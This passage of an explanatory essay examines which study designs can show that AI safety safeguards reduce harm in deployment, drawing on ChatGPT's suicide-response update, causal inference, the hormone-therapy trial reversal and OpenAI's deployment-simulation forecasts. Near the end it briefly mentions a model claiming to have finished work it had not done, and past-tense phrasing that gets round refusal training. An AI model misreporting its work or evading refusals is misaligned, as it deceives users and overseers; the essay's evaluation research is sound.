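# Which evidence designs can establish that an AI safety intervention works in deployment

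## What does it mean for a safeguard to work in deployment?

A safeguard, or safety intervention, is any change a developer makes to an AI model, or to the system around it, to reduce harm. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, adding a classifier that screens messages, and showing a crisis notice with a phone number. To show that a safeguard works, developers mostly rely on offline evaluations, which are tests run outside real use on a fixed or constructed set of inputs. (A benchmark is a standardised offline evaluation.) The public, however, usually wants to know whether fewer people come to harm once the safeguard is running in the product.

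An update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, illustrates the difference. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version trained to respond better to users in distress, including those who mention suicide. OpenAI also widened access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The claim that this update "works" could mean any of four things.

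### The chain from test score to harm

A safeguard could be said to work if it raises a model's test score. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders rated the new model 91% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wants, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of replies that kept to the company's content rules rose from 0.874 to 0.933 in tests about intent to self-harm, and from 0.805 to 0.890 in tests about self-harm instructions. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The scores therefore show only that, on these inputs and according to this grader, the new model replies better than the old one.

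Working in deployment could also mean that the model behaves better in production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a released system handles. OpenAI estimated that the rate of replies about self-harm and suicide that did not meet its standard fell by 65% in this traffic. The offline failure rate had dropped from 23% to 9%, a 61% fall that happens to be close to the traffic estimate. Failures on the addendum's two self-harm tests fell by less, 47% and 44%. None of these figures had to match the traffic estimate, which covers the additional safeguards as well as the new model and depends on how well OpenAI can find very rare conversations.

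A safeguard can also score well on a test and still fail in situations the test leaves out. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. In all but eight conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. After that, the chatbots differed widely. One kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and another through 9.94. An evaluation that graded only first replies would have scored all 17 almost the same. The audit is also an offline evaluation, and it accessed the models through an API, without the instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add, so the ranking could differ in the apps people use.

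In a third sense, a safeguard works if the user then takes a protective step, such as calling a crisis line, telling a friend or putting pills out of reach. Figures on this are scarce. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, advertised the US suicide hotline for 16 days to people who searched for suicide-related terms. Google showed the advertisement 16,505 times, people clicked on it 664 times, and 101 calls followed, or about six for every thousand showings. That rate can't be assumed to apply to a chatbot in mid-conversation, and the count doesn't show how many callers would have called anyway. No such count is available for chatbots. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend. They cite one interview study of adults who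 had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line despite the chatbot's referrals, and some found the referral distressing.

Accurate detection does not show that a safeguard improves outcomes either. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that acting on a system's accurate predictions may not improve the outcomes it predicts. A classifier could identify suicidal users almost perfectly and still trigger a message that helps none of them.

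Last, "it works" could mean less harm: fewer suicide attempts, injuries and deaths. A call to a crisis service reduces harm only if the service helps. According to Zuromski and colleagues, text-based crisis services staffed by humans reduce short-term distress, but the evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour is insufficient. Replies and calls are both surrogate endpoints, which are easily measured outcomes used in place of the one that matters. OpenAI's announcement contains no figures on calls, attempts or deaths. A safeguard might also reduce harm without improving any score for the quality of replies, for example by reminding people to take a break.

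### The causal effect of a safeguard

To say that a safeguard reduced harm is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Statisticians have a notation for this. Take one user who mentions suicide, and let Y be 1 if that user attempts suicide in the next 30 days and 0 if not. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the user gets the safeguard, and Y(0) for the outcome of the same person over the same 30 days without it. The causal effect of the safeguard on this user is

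Y(1) − Y(0).

A value of −1 means the safeguard prevented an attempt, +1 means it caused one, and 0 means it made no difference. Y(1) and Y(0) are the user's potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman formalised the concept of potential outcomes in 1923, and Donald Rubin developed it in the 1970s. Greenland and Robins complain in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (2009) that the best-known account gives Rubin credit that belongs to Neyman.

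That account is Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, and it also gave the central difficulty its name. The "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" is that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same user. Once the user has received the safeguard, Y(0) is gone for good. What remains possible is to estimate an average. If E stands for the average over all users, then

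E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

and the right-hand side needs only two separate averages, which can come from different people.

A safeguard can help some users and harm others even if its average effect is zero. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins imagine 20 members of Zeus's family who might receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all had the operation, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant kills six who would have lived and saves six who would have died. A crisis referral could similarly steady some users and upset others. Even a perfect trial could not count how many users were in each group, because no one can observe both outcomes for the same person.

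An effect is also always relative to some alternative, as Holland stresses. OpenAI's 65% compares the October system with the August version of GPT-5. The company also reports that clinicians saw 52% fewer undesired answers on hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, but that comparison is with GPT-4o, an older model, so the two figures are effects of different replacements. "The update" is ambiguous too, because the new model arrived alongside the hotlines, the rerouting and the reminders, and the effect of the package may differ from the effect of the model alone. The notation also assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on who else has the safeguard, a dependence statisticians call interference.

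### A comparison that gets the sign wrong

Comparing users who got the safeguard with users who did not can give a misleading estimate of its effect. Suppose that a chatbot transfers a conversation to a more careful model whenever a classifier detects signs of danger. In this invented example, 100,000 users mention suicide, of whom 20,000 are at high risk and 80,000 at lower risk, and the safeguard cuts everyone's risk of an attempt by a fifth.

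| | Risk without safeguard | Risk with safeguard | Users who got it | Users who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5% | 4% | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Lower risk | 0.5% | 0.4% | 8,000 | 72,000 |

Among all 100,000 users, there would be 1,400 attempts if nobody had the safeguard and 1,120 if everybody did, so its average causal effect is −0.28 percentage points. The observed totals suggest the opposite. There are 640 + 32 = 672 attempts among the 24,000 users with the safeguard, a rate of 2.8%, and 200 + 360 = 560 among the 76,000 without it, a rate of 0.74%. An analyst with only these totals would conclude that the safeguard nearly quadruples the risk and should be removed.

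The error has an exact size. Had the 24,000 users gone without the safeguard, 840 of them, or 3.5%, would have made an attempt. The raw difference therefore splits into two parts:

2.06 points = (2.80 − 3.50) + (3.50 − 0.74) = −0.70 + 2.76.

The −0.70 is the safeguard's effect on the people who got it, which is larger than the overall −0.28 because most of them were at high risk. The 2.76 is the difference in risk that existed before the safeguard had any effect. This difference is due to confounding, which means that the compared groups differ in something other than the safeguard that also affects the outcome. Greenland and Robins define confounding as a gap between the groups' average Y(0).

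The same pattern appears among real patients in psychiatry. The review *Risk Estimates and Risk Factors Related to Psychiatric Inpatient Suicide* cites a study in which people who had been psychiatric inpatients within the past year had 44 times the suicide risk of the general population, compared with 8 times for outpatients and 6 times for people on psychiatric medication. The review attributes this to selection, since the people in most danger get the most care. Steeg, Carr and colleagues (2018), in *Suicide and all-cause mortality following routine hospital management of self-harm*, tried to correct for selection using the records of 31,725 people who had come to English hospitals after harming themselves. Patients admitted to a psychiatric bed were 2.46 times as likely as the rest to die by suicide within a year. When the researchers matched them with patients whose recorded characteristics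 made admission about equally likely, the ratio fell to 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.92). That range is consistent with admission preventing about a third of suicides or nearly doubling them. Matching lowered the ratio for referral to outpatient care only from 2.38 to 1.86, and the records included no measure of how strongly each patient had intended to die. The researchers could not say whether the remaining excess came from the care or from such gaps in the data.

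In the invented example, an analyst who knew each user's risk could find the safeguard's true effect by comparing users with the same risk. Real logs contain only some of the relevant information, but random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides which of the 100,000 users get the safeguard, each half will contain about 10,000 high-risk and 40,000 lower-risk users. There will be about 400 + 160 = 560 attempts (1.12%) in the half with the safeguard and about 500 + 200 = 700 (1.40%) in the other half. The difference, −0.28 percentage points, is the true effect, and the analyst can find it without knowing who was at high risk. Factors that nobody recorded are balanced in the same way, because the coin toss is unrelated to anything about the user.

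Random assignment balances the groups only on average. As Greenland and Robins point out, chance can still put more of the at-risk users in one group, and that is also confounding. Large imbalances become less likely as the groups grow, and the confidence interval accounts for the chance imbalance that may remain. It doesn't account for bias from events after assignment. If distressed users in one group are more likely to delete the app than those in the other, and their outcomes are lost as a result, the comparison becomes biased.

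### Four kinds of validity

Confounding is one of the ways a study can mislead. The methodologists William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell grouped these ways under four headings, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts to trials of AI. The headings apply to the ChatGPT update as follows.

- Construct validity concerns whether the measure captures what people care about, here whether a reply that complies with OpenAI's guidelines is a good reply to a suicidal person, a matter on which the company's clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.
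- Internal validity concerns whether the update caused the 65% fall, or whether the mix of users or the method of finding such conversations changed between August and October.
- External validity concerns whether the result holds beyond the people and the model in the study, for instance for teenagers who hint at suicide without naming it, or for the next version of ChatGPT.
- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data are plentiful and precise enough to support the stated effect, which is hard when so few users show signs of suicidal intent and far fewer make an attempt.

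Strength under one heading does not make up for weakness under another. A well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome gives what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". The audit of 17 chatbots may have this problem. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped recommending outside help sooner. Whether that is a decline depends on how persistent a chatbot ought to be, which Nepal and colleagues call an open question, and a larger sample of scripted conversations would not answer it.

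### The study designs

Studies of safeguards differ in what they set side by side.

- An offline evaluation compares the replies of a model with and without the safeguard to the same prepared inputs.
- A deployment simulation has a new model write the next reply in real past conversations, and compares the rate of bad replies with the rate that users meet after release, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes.
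- A before-and-after comparison, such as the one behind OpenAI's 65%, compares traffic or users after the change with traffic or users before it.
- Other non-randomised comparisons set people who got the safeguard against people who did not, usually with some adjustment for the differences between them, as in the English hospital study.
- A randomised trial, which online companies often call an A/B test, compares users to whom chance gave the safeguard with users to whom chance gave the earlier version.

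## What did hormone replacement therapy teach medicine about evidence?

Non-randomised comparisons and randomised trials gave opposite answers about whether hormone replacement therapy (HRT) prevents heart disease. HRT replaces the estrogen that the body largely stops making at menopause, which relieves hot flashes and other symptoms and prevents bone loss. Women who still have a uterus also take a progestin, a second hormone, because estrogen alone can raise their risk of cancer of the uterine lining. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because doctors had come to think that hormones also protected the heart.

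### Fewer heart attacks among hormone users

That belief rested mostly on cohort studies, in which researchers follow a group of people, record who takes a treatment and count who falls ill. One of the largest, the Nurses' Health Study, began in 1976 with 121,700 female nurses aged 30 to 55, who answered a questionnaire about their health and hormone use every two years. In 1991 Meir Stampfer and Graham Colditz pooled the existing studies and estimated that estrogen users had about half the risk of heart disease. Ten-year results from 48,470 of the nurses appeared the same year. 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical papers, points out that the hormone users were leaner, which might have exaggerated the benefit.

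The researchers studying the nurses tried to adjust for such differences. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) followed 70,533 postmenopausal women without heart disease for up to 20 years. The women had 1,258 major coronary events, 80% of which were confirmed from medical records and similar evidence. Adjusted only for age, the risk for women currently taking hormones was 0.54 times that of women who had never taken them. Adjustment for weight, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure, cholesterol and family history raised the figure to 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). Further adjustment for diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. A hidden difference between the groups would have had to matter more than all of these factors together to explain the remaining gap in risk.

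Other cohorts showed a similar benefit. A 1998 pooled analysis of the observational studies, which *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites, gave relative risks of 0.70 for estrogen alone and 0.66 for estrogen with a progestin. The absolute benefit looked modest but worthwhile. Among nurses aged 55 to 59 who had never used hormones, 17.4 per 10,000 had a major coronary event each year. A relative risk of 0.61 implies about seven fewer events a year for every 10,000 women.

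### The two trials

*Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention* (Hulley, Grady and colleagues, 1998) reported the results of the first large trial, the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS). The trial randomly assigned 2,763 women who already had heart disease, with an average age of 66.7, to a daily tablet of estrogen and progestin or an identical placebo. Observational studies of such patients had reported 35% to 80% fewer repeat events among hormone users. After an average of 4.1 years, 172 women in the hormone group and 176 in the placebo group had suffered a heart attack or died of heart disease. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' event rates, was 0.99 (0.80 to 1.22).

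That average combined a hazard ratio of 1.52 in the first year with ratios of 1.00 in the second, 0.87 in the third and 0.67 after that. Hulley and colleagues advised against starting hormones to protect the heart, but thought that women already taking them could reasonably continue. The later ratios are weaker evidence than the overall one because randomisation makes the groups comparable only at the start. By year four, the comparison includes only women who have not yet had an event. If hormones have already harmed the most vulnerable women in one group, those who remain in it will be less vulnerable on average than those in the other.

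HERS left open whether hormones would protect healthy women. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large US research programme, tested this in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, with an average age of 63.3. Chance assigned 8,506 to estrogen plus progestin and 8,102 to placebo. The Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators (2002), in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*, reported these results after an average of 5.2 years:

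| Outcome | Cases per 10,000 women a year, hormones | Cases per 10,000 women a year, placebo | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | 2.13 (1.39 to 3.25) |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | 1.26 (1.00 to 1.59) |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.92) |
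| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | 0.66 (0.45 to 0.98) |
| Death from any cause | 52 | 53 | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.18) |

The nurses' figures implied about seven fewer coronary events a year per 10,000 women on hormone therapy, but the trial found seven more. The added risk was small for an individual woman, but millions of healthy women were taking the drug partly to prevent heart disease, and the result was reason enough to stop using it for prevention.

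The WHI's heart disease result was less certain than accounts of the trial often suggest. The trial was due to run for 8.5 years, but its monitoring board recommended stopping early because the breast cancer result, unlike the heart disease result, had crossed a limit set in advance. Correcting for the board's repeated looks at the data widened the confidence interval for heart disease to 0.85 to 1.97, which no longer rules out a small benefit but does rule out a 40% reduction in risk.

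The trial also departed from its plan in ways that could bias its results. During the trial, 42% of the hormone group and 38% of the placebo group stopped taking their tablets at some point. Counting women only while they kept taking their tablets raised the hazard ratio to 1.51, so poor adherence had probably hidden some harm. Clinic gynaecologists learned the assignments of 3,444 women on hormones and 548 on placebo in order to manage vaginal bleeding, but the physicians who classified the heart attacks did not know which women were taking hormones.

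### Why the answers differed

One explanation for the gap is that hormone users were already healthier and richer. A woman who asks for preventive treatment may also see her doctor more often, eat better and have the money to do both. Hulley and colleagues raised this possibility in 1998, and the 2000 analysis of the nurses adjusted for neither income nor education. A later analysis of the same nurses adjusted for their own and their husbands' education, among many other factors, and its estimate was still 0.68. Mittleman (2026) concludes from this, in the lecture slides *Target Trial Emulation*, that confounding is unlikely to explain the gap.

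The nurses' results for stroke support the same conclusion. Nurses taking estrogen with a progestin had 1.45 times the stroke risk of those who had never used hormones, almost the same as the trial's 1.41. Smoking, poverty and poor medical care cause strokes as well as heart attacks. If hormone users had been healthy enough to make a harmful drug look protective against heart attacks, their stroke risk should have looked lower too.

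Another explanation is that the cohorts missed heart attacks that happened soon after women started treatment. Grodstein and colleagues classified each nurse by the answers she gave at the start of a two-year period. Suppose a nurse reported in January that she had never used hormones, started them in March and had a heart attack in October. The study would count her heart attack among the never-users. Women classified as current users were already taking hormones when they answered. Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged that they probably underestimated duration of use by about a year and had limited ability to study the first months of use.

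A harmful drug can look protective if a study misses the heart attacks that happen soon after treatment starts. Imagine 10,000 women who start hormones and 10,000 similar women who do not. In each group, 400 women have badly diseased arteries and a 10% yearly risk of a heart attack, while the other 9,600 have a yearly risk of 0.2%. Hormones triple the risk for the 400 in the first year and have no effect afterwards.

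| | Started hormones | Did not start |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in year 1 | 139 | 59 |
| High-risk women left at the start of year 2 | 280 | 360 |
| Heart attacks in year 2 | 47 | 55 |

Researchers who began follow-up in year 2 would find about 14% less heart disease among the hormone users, although the drug had caused 80 heart attacks and prevented none. Epidemiologists call this bias depletion of susceptibles.

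Alongside its hormone trial, the Women's Health Initiative (WHI) followed women who had decided for themselves whether to take hormones. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) reported hazard ratios in this group that were 39% to 48% lower than in the trial. When analysts separated these women by how long they had been taking hormones, the results for heart disease became consistent with the trial's, according to *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference*.

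But depletion alone probably can't explain a relative risk of 0.61. In the trial's first year, 51 women per 10,000 on hormones developed heart disease, against 29 on placebo, so early harm removed about 22 extra women per 10,000 from the hormone group. At 30 cases a year, about 150 more women per 10,000 would develop heart disease over the next five years. Even if all 22 would otherwise have been among those 150, removing them would lower the relative risk only to about 0.85.

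The women also differed in age. Most hormone users in the cohorts had started around menopause, while two-thirds of the women in the WHI trial were 60 or older. According to the "timing hypothesis", estrogen helps arteries that are still healthy and harms those already diseased. If so, the results of both kinds of study could be correct for the women enrolled. The trial offered little support for this hypothesis, since there was no noteworthy difference in the heart effect by age. I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) reports a later analysis of the same trial, which found no reduction in heart disease during the first three to six years even among women who started close to menopause.

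### The cohort analysed as a trial

*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) tested these explanations by reanalysing the nurses' data to imitate the WHI trial. Its co-authors included Francine Grodstein and JoAnn Manson, who had led the 2000 analysis. In this approach, now called target trial emulation, researchers write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then analyse existing records to match it as closely as possible.

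Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, list seven things that the plan must specify: who is eligible, the treatment strategies being compared, how people are assigned to them, when follow-up starts and ends, the outcome, the effect to be estimated, and the method of analysis. Specifying these exposes a flaw in the usual cohort analysis. A trial can only assign a woman to start hormones or not to start them; it can't assign her to be a "current user" who began years ago or someone who will never take them.

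| | WHI trial | Usual cohort analysis | 2008 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Women starting hormones or placebo | Current users and never-users | Women starting hormones and women not starting |
| Recent hormone use | None for at least three months | Allowed, often for years | None for two years |
| Who decides | Chance | The woman and her doctor | The woman and her doctor |
| Follow-up starts | At assignment | Often years after the first tablet | When the woman starts or does not start |
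| Later changes in use | Women stay in their assigned group | Women move between groups | Women stay in their original group |

The reanalysis went as follows.

1. Hernán and colleagues treated one of the two-yearly questionnaires as the opening of a trial and picked out the women who would have been eligible, including only those who had not recently used hormones.
2. They divided these women into those who then started estrogen with a progestin and those who did not.
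3. They counted heart disease in both groups from that point on. A woman stayed in her group even if she later stopped or started treatment, which mirrors the "intention-to-treat" analysis of a real trial.
4. They repeated the process at later questionnaires. A woman who did not start hormones in one emulated trial could enter the next and start them there.
5. They combined the emulated trials, adjusting for differences between the groups at the outset. Because one woman can appear in several trials, such an analysis also has to correct its confidence intervals.

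Among the nurses, women who started hormones had a hazard ratio for heart disease of 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) over the first two years. In the first two years of the WHI, 79 women on hormones and 53 on placebo developed heart disease. After dividing by time at risk, the ratio is also 1.42. The exact match is partly luck, because the interval around the nurses' figure is so wide, but the original analysis had shown no sign of early harm. It put the relative risk in the first recorded year of use at 0.40, based on nine cases.

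Over the whole follow-up, the reanalysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18), which shows no clear effect in either direction. Mittleman's slides contrast the older estimate of 0.68 with the two-year figure of 1.42, which makes the reversal look more complete than it was. On a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving a risk are steps of equal size, the change from 0.68 to 0.96 covers 57% of the distance to the WHI's final hazard ratio of 1.24.

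Much of the remaining discrepancy may come from the women's ages. The hazard ratio was 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) for the others, and the WHI had many more women in the older group. Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the discrepancy. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the difference between their two age groups could be due to chance (P = 0.08), and the later analysis of the trial found no early benefit in the younger women.

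Women still chose whether to start hormones, so the new method, like the old one, could mislead if researchers failed to measure something that influenced the choice. Hernán and Robins warn that this problem may be especially serious when the comparison is with no treatment, because people who seek treatment differ from those who do not. They suggest two checks. Researchers can test whether the groups differ in an outcome that the treatment should not affect, such as pneumonia. They can also emulate the reverse trial, in which users either stop or continue. If starting and stopping hormones both appear to prevent disease, at least one of the comparisons is unfair. Researchers can apply the new method to AI safeguards, provided the logs record when each user first received one.

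### The warnings on the label

After the WHI results, the FDA, the US drug regulator, put a boxed warning, its most prominent type, on hormone products. On 10 November 2025 it announced that it would remove most of that warning, including the statements on cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*, reports that the decision followed the recommendation of an expert panel convened in July. The warning about endometrial cancer would stay on whole-body products that contain estrogen alone, and labels would recommend starting whole-body treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause (Femtech Insider, *FDA Removes Black Box Warnings from Menopausal HRT Products*, 2025). The FDA has since approved new labels for a first batch of six products, and 29 companies have submitted changes.

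Officials argued that the old warning had frightened women away from a useful treatment. The FDA estimates that millions avoided the therapy because of an outdated analysis, according to ABC News' *FDA removes 'black box' warning label on hormone replacement therapy for menopause* (2025). The agency also points to randomised studies in which women who started treatment within ten years of menopause had fewer fractures and lower mortality.

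Some doctors thought the process behind the FDA's decision to remove the warning was flawed, and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary had called the label outdated and unnecessary (Perrone, 2025, *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*). The American Society of Clinical Oncology, quoted by Consultant360, warned that whole-body hormone therapy remains unsuitable for people who have had breast cancer.

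The evidence supports part of the FDA's case. The WHI tested one combined tablet in women mostly over 60, but the warning covered more than 20 pills, patches and creams. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the WHI's separate trial of estrogen alone found no significant increase in coronary heart disease. A single warning for every product and age went further than those results. But the randomised data on younger women haven't shown that hormones protect the heart, so the WHI writing group's advice against using the combined tablet to prevent heart disease still fits the evidence.

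### How often do the two kinds of study disagree?

The hormone case is famous because the disagreement was so large, which makes it a poor guide to how often such disagreements occur. Researchers have tried to measure their frequency directly.

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) reported that later research had either contradicted or found weaker effects than five of six highly cited non-randomised studies, compared with nine of 39 randomised trials. Six is a small sample, and highly cited papers tend to report striking results, which are more likely to shrink when studied again.

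Broader comparisons show closer agreement, on average, between observational studies and randomized trials. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* describes a review of 99 studies on five clinical topics, in which Concato and colleagues found that the average results of the two designs were remarkably similar. However, the same article cites a 1982 study by Sacks, which found that past patients used for comparison did worse than the untreated groups in trials, and that statistical adjustment did not seem to remove the bias. In 2014 Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero combined 14 methodological reviews for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The trials' odds ratios were on average 1.08 times those of the observational studies (0.96 to 1.22), where 1 would mean no average difference.

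The pattern is similar for side effects. *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials* found that trials and observational studies agreed in most comparisons. The major exception was again hormone therapy, where breast cancer increased in the trials and decreased in the observational studies. However, most of the comparisons that agreed had found no significant effect, which is easier for two methods to agree on than the size of a benefit.

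In 2023, Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues reported a more direct test of target trial emulation, RCT-DUPLICATE, which used insurance records to emulate 32 drug trials. The correlation between the emulated and real results was 0.82, and about two-thirds of the emulated estimates fell inside the real trial's confidence interval. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records allowed the researchers to copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16.

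*Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* (Bolland, Grey and colleagues, 2015) held even more constant by drawing both analyses from one WHI trial. The trial tested calcium and vitamin D, but also let women take their own supplements. The paper compared the effect of the assigned supplements with the apparent effect of supplements that women in the placebo group had chosen to take. The two analyses agreed on five of eight outcomes. They mostly disagreed on heart attacks and strokes, even after adjustment, and whether they agreed on breast cancer depended on the method of adjustment. The WHI's separate observational study agreed with the trial on four of the eight outcomes.

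An optimist can argue from the close emulations in RCT-DUPLICATE that non-randomised studies mostly fail for reasons that researchers can identify and fix. When researchers ask the same question as the trial, measure the same outcome in similar people, and start follow-up when treatment starts, their results usually match the trial's. On this reading, the hormone cohorts went wrong largely because they compared the wrong groups of women.

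A sceptic would reply that an average near 1 is compatible with large errors in individual studies, because an overestimate in one cancels an underestimate in another. Someone deciding about a single treatment needs the study of that treatment to be right. Both analyses also had the benefit of hindsight. The reanalysis of the nurses' data appeared six years after the WHI results, when everyone knew the answer it ought to approach, and RCT-DUPLICATE separated the close emulations from the rest after its results were known. Before the trial, the nurses' study looked reliable by all the usual standards, because it was large and long, and adjustment barely changed its findings.

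The optimist has the stronger case on method, because researchers can see the flaw in comparing current users with never-users without running a trial. But the sceptic is more persuasive on whether to trust a particular non-randomised result that no trial has checked, because a third of the RCT-DUPLICATE estimates fell outside the trial's confidence interval even though experienced researchers were deliberately copying a known trial.

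### Where the analogy stops

The hormone cohort studies counted heart attacks, the outcome that mattered, but the women who took hormones were not comparable to those who did not. A benchmark gives the same prompts to a model with and without the safeguard, so the comparison is fair, but it grades replies instead of counting injuries or deaths. Better adjustment for confounding would not fix this problem with the outcome measure.

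Benchmarks are closer to medicine's surrogate endpoints, such as the suppression of irregular heartbeats. Certain drugs suppressed them, but a randomised trial showed that the drugs caused more deaths. HRT is a milder example. In HERS, it lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol by 11% and raised "good" HDL cholesterol by 10% relative to placebo, but did not reduce heart attacks. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) makes the same criticism of medical AI, which developers mostly judge by expert opinion and intermediate predictions instead of by what happens to patients.

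The hormone case is therefore mainly a warning about comparisons made in production without randomisation, such as OpenAI's estimate of a 65% fall in bad replies after its October update, or any future comparison of users who saw a crisis message with users who did not. These comparisons use real conversations, and might one day use real injuries and deaths, but confounding can distort them however large the sample. The nurses' study had 70,533 women, and its confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.71 was far from the trial's estimate of 1.29. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could calculate a much narrower interval and be just as wrong.

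## How well do offline tests predict what a deployed model does?

A model can score well on tests before release and still behave badly once people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evaluation gap" and gives three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, for instance because a model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Second, good scores can coexist with bad behaviour in use. In one study the report cites, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. These models had benchmark scores similar to the originals' but made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often. Third, nobody can list every way a model might fail. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense can get round a model's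 refusal training.

Benchmarks also leave out how often each situation arises. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make such requests. In one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. Out of every 100,000 requests of all kinds, the model would therefore fail to refuse about one request about self-harm and 900 for sexual content, an 800-fold difference. The paper's own table gives 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.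 The calculation also assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation avoids that assumption by testing a new model on real conversations. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method's five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
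2. The new model writes the next reply, in software that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. Another model uses these prompts to label the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

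Most offline evaluations lack the last step. Later data could contradict a forecast of 25 hateful replies per 100,000, but not a benchmark score of 0.93, because the score isn't a prediction about real use.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The first set of conversations came from GPT-5, so the study made forecasts for only the other three releases. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern the content of replies, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model has not done. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

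The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones six weeks later, on 20 April 2026. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the following day, so the team made its final forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but after the model was in use.

### How close the forecasts came

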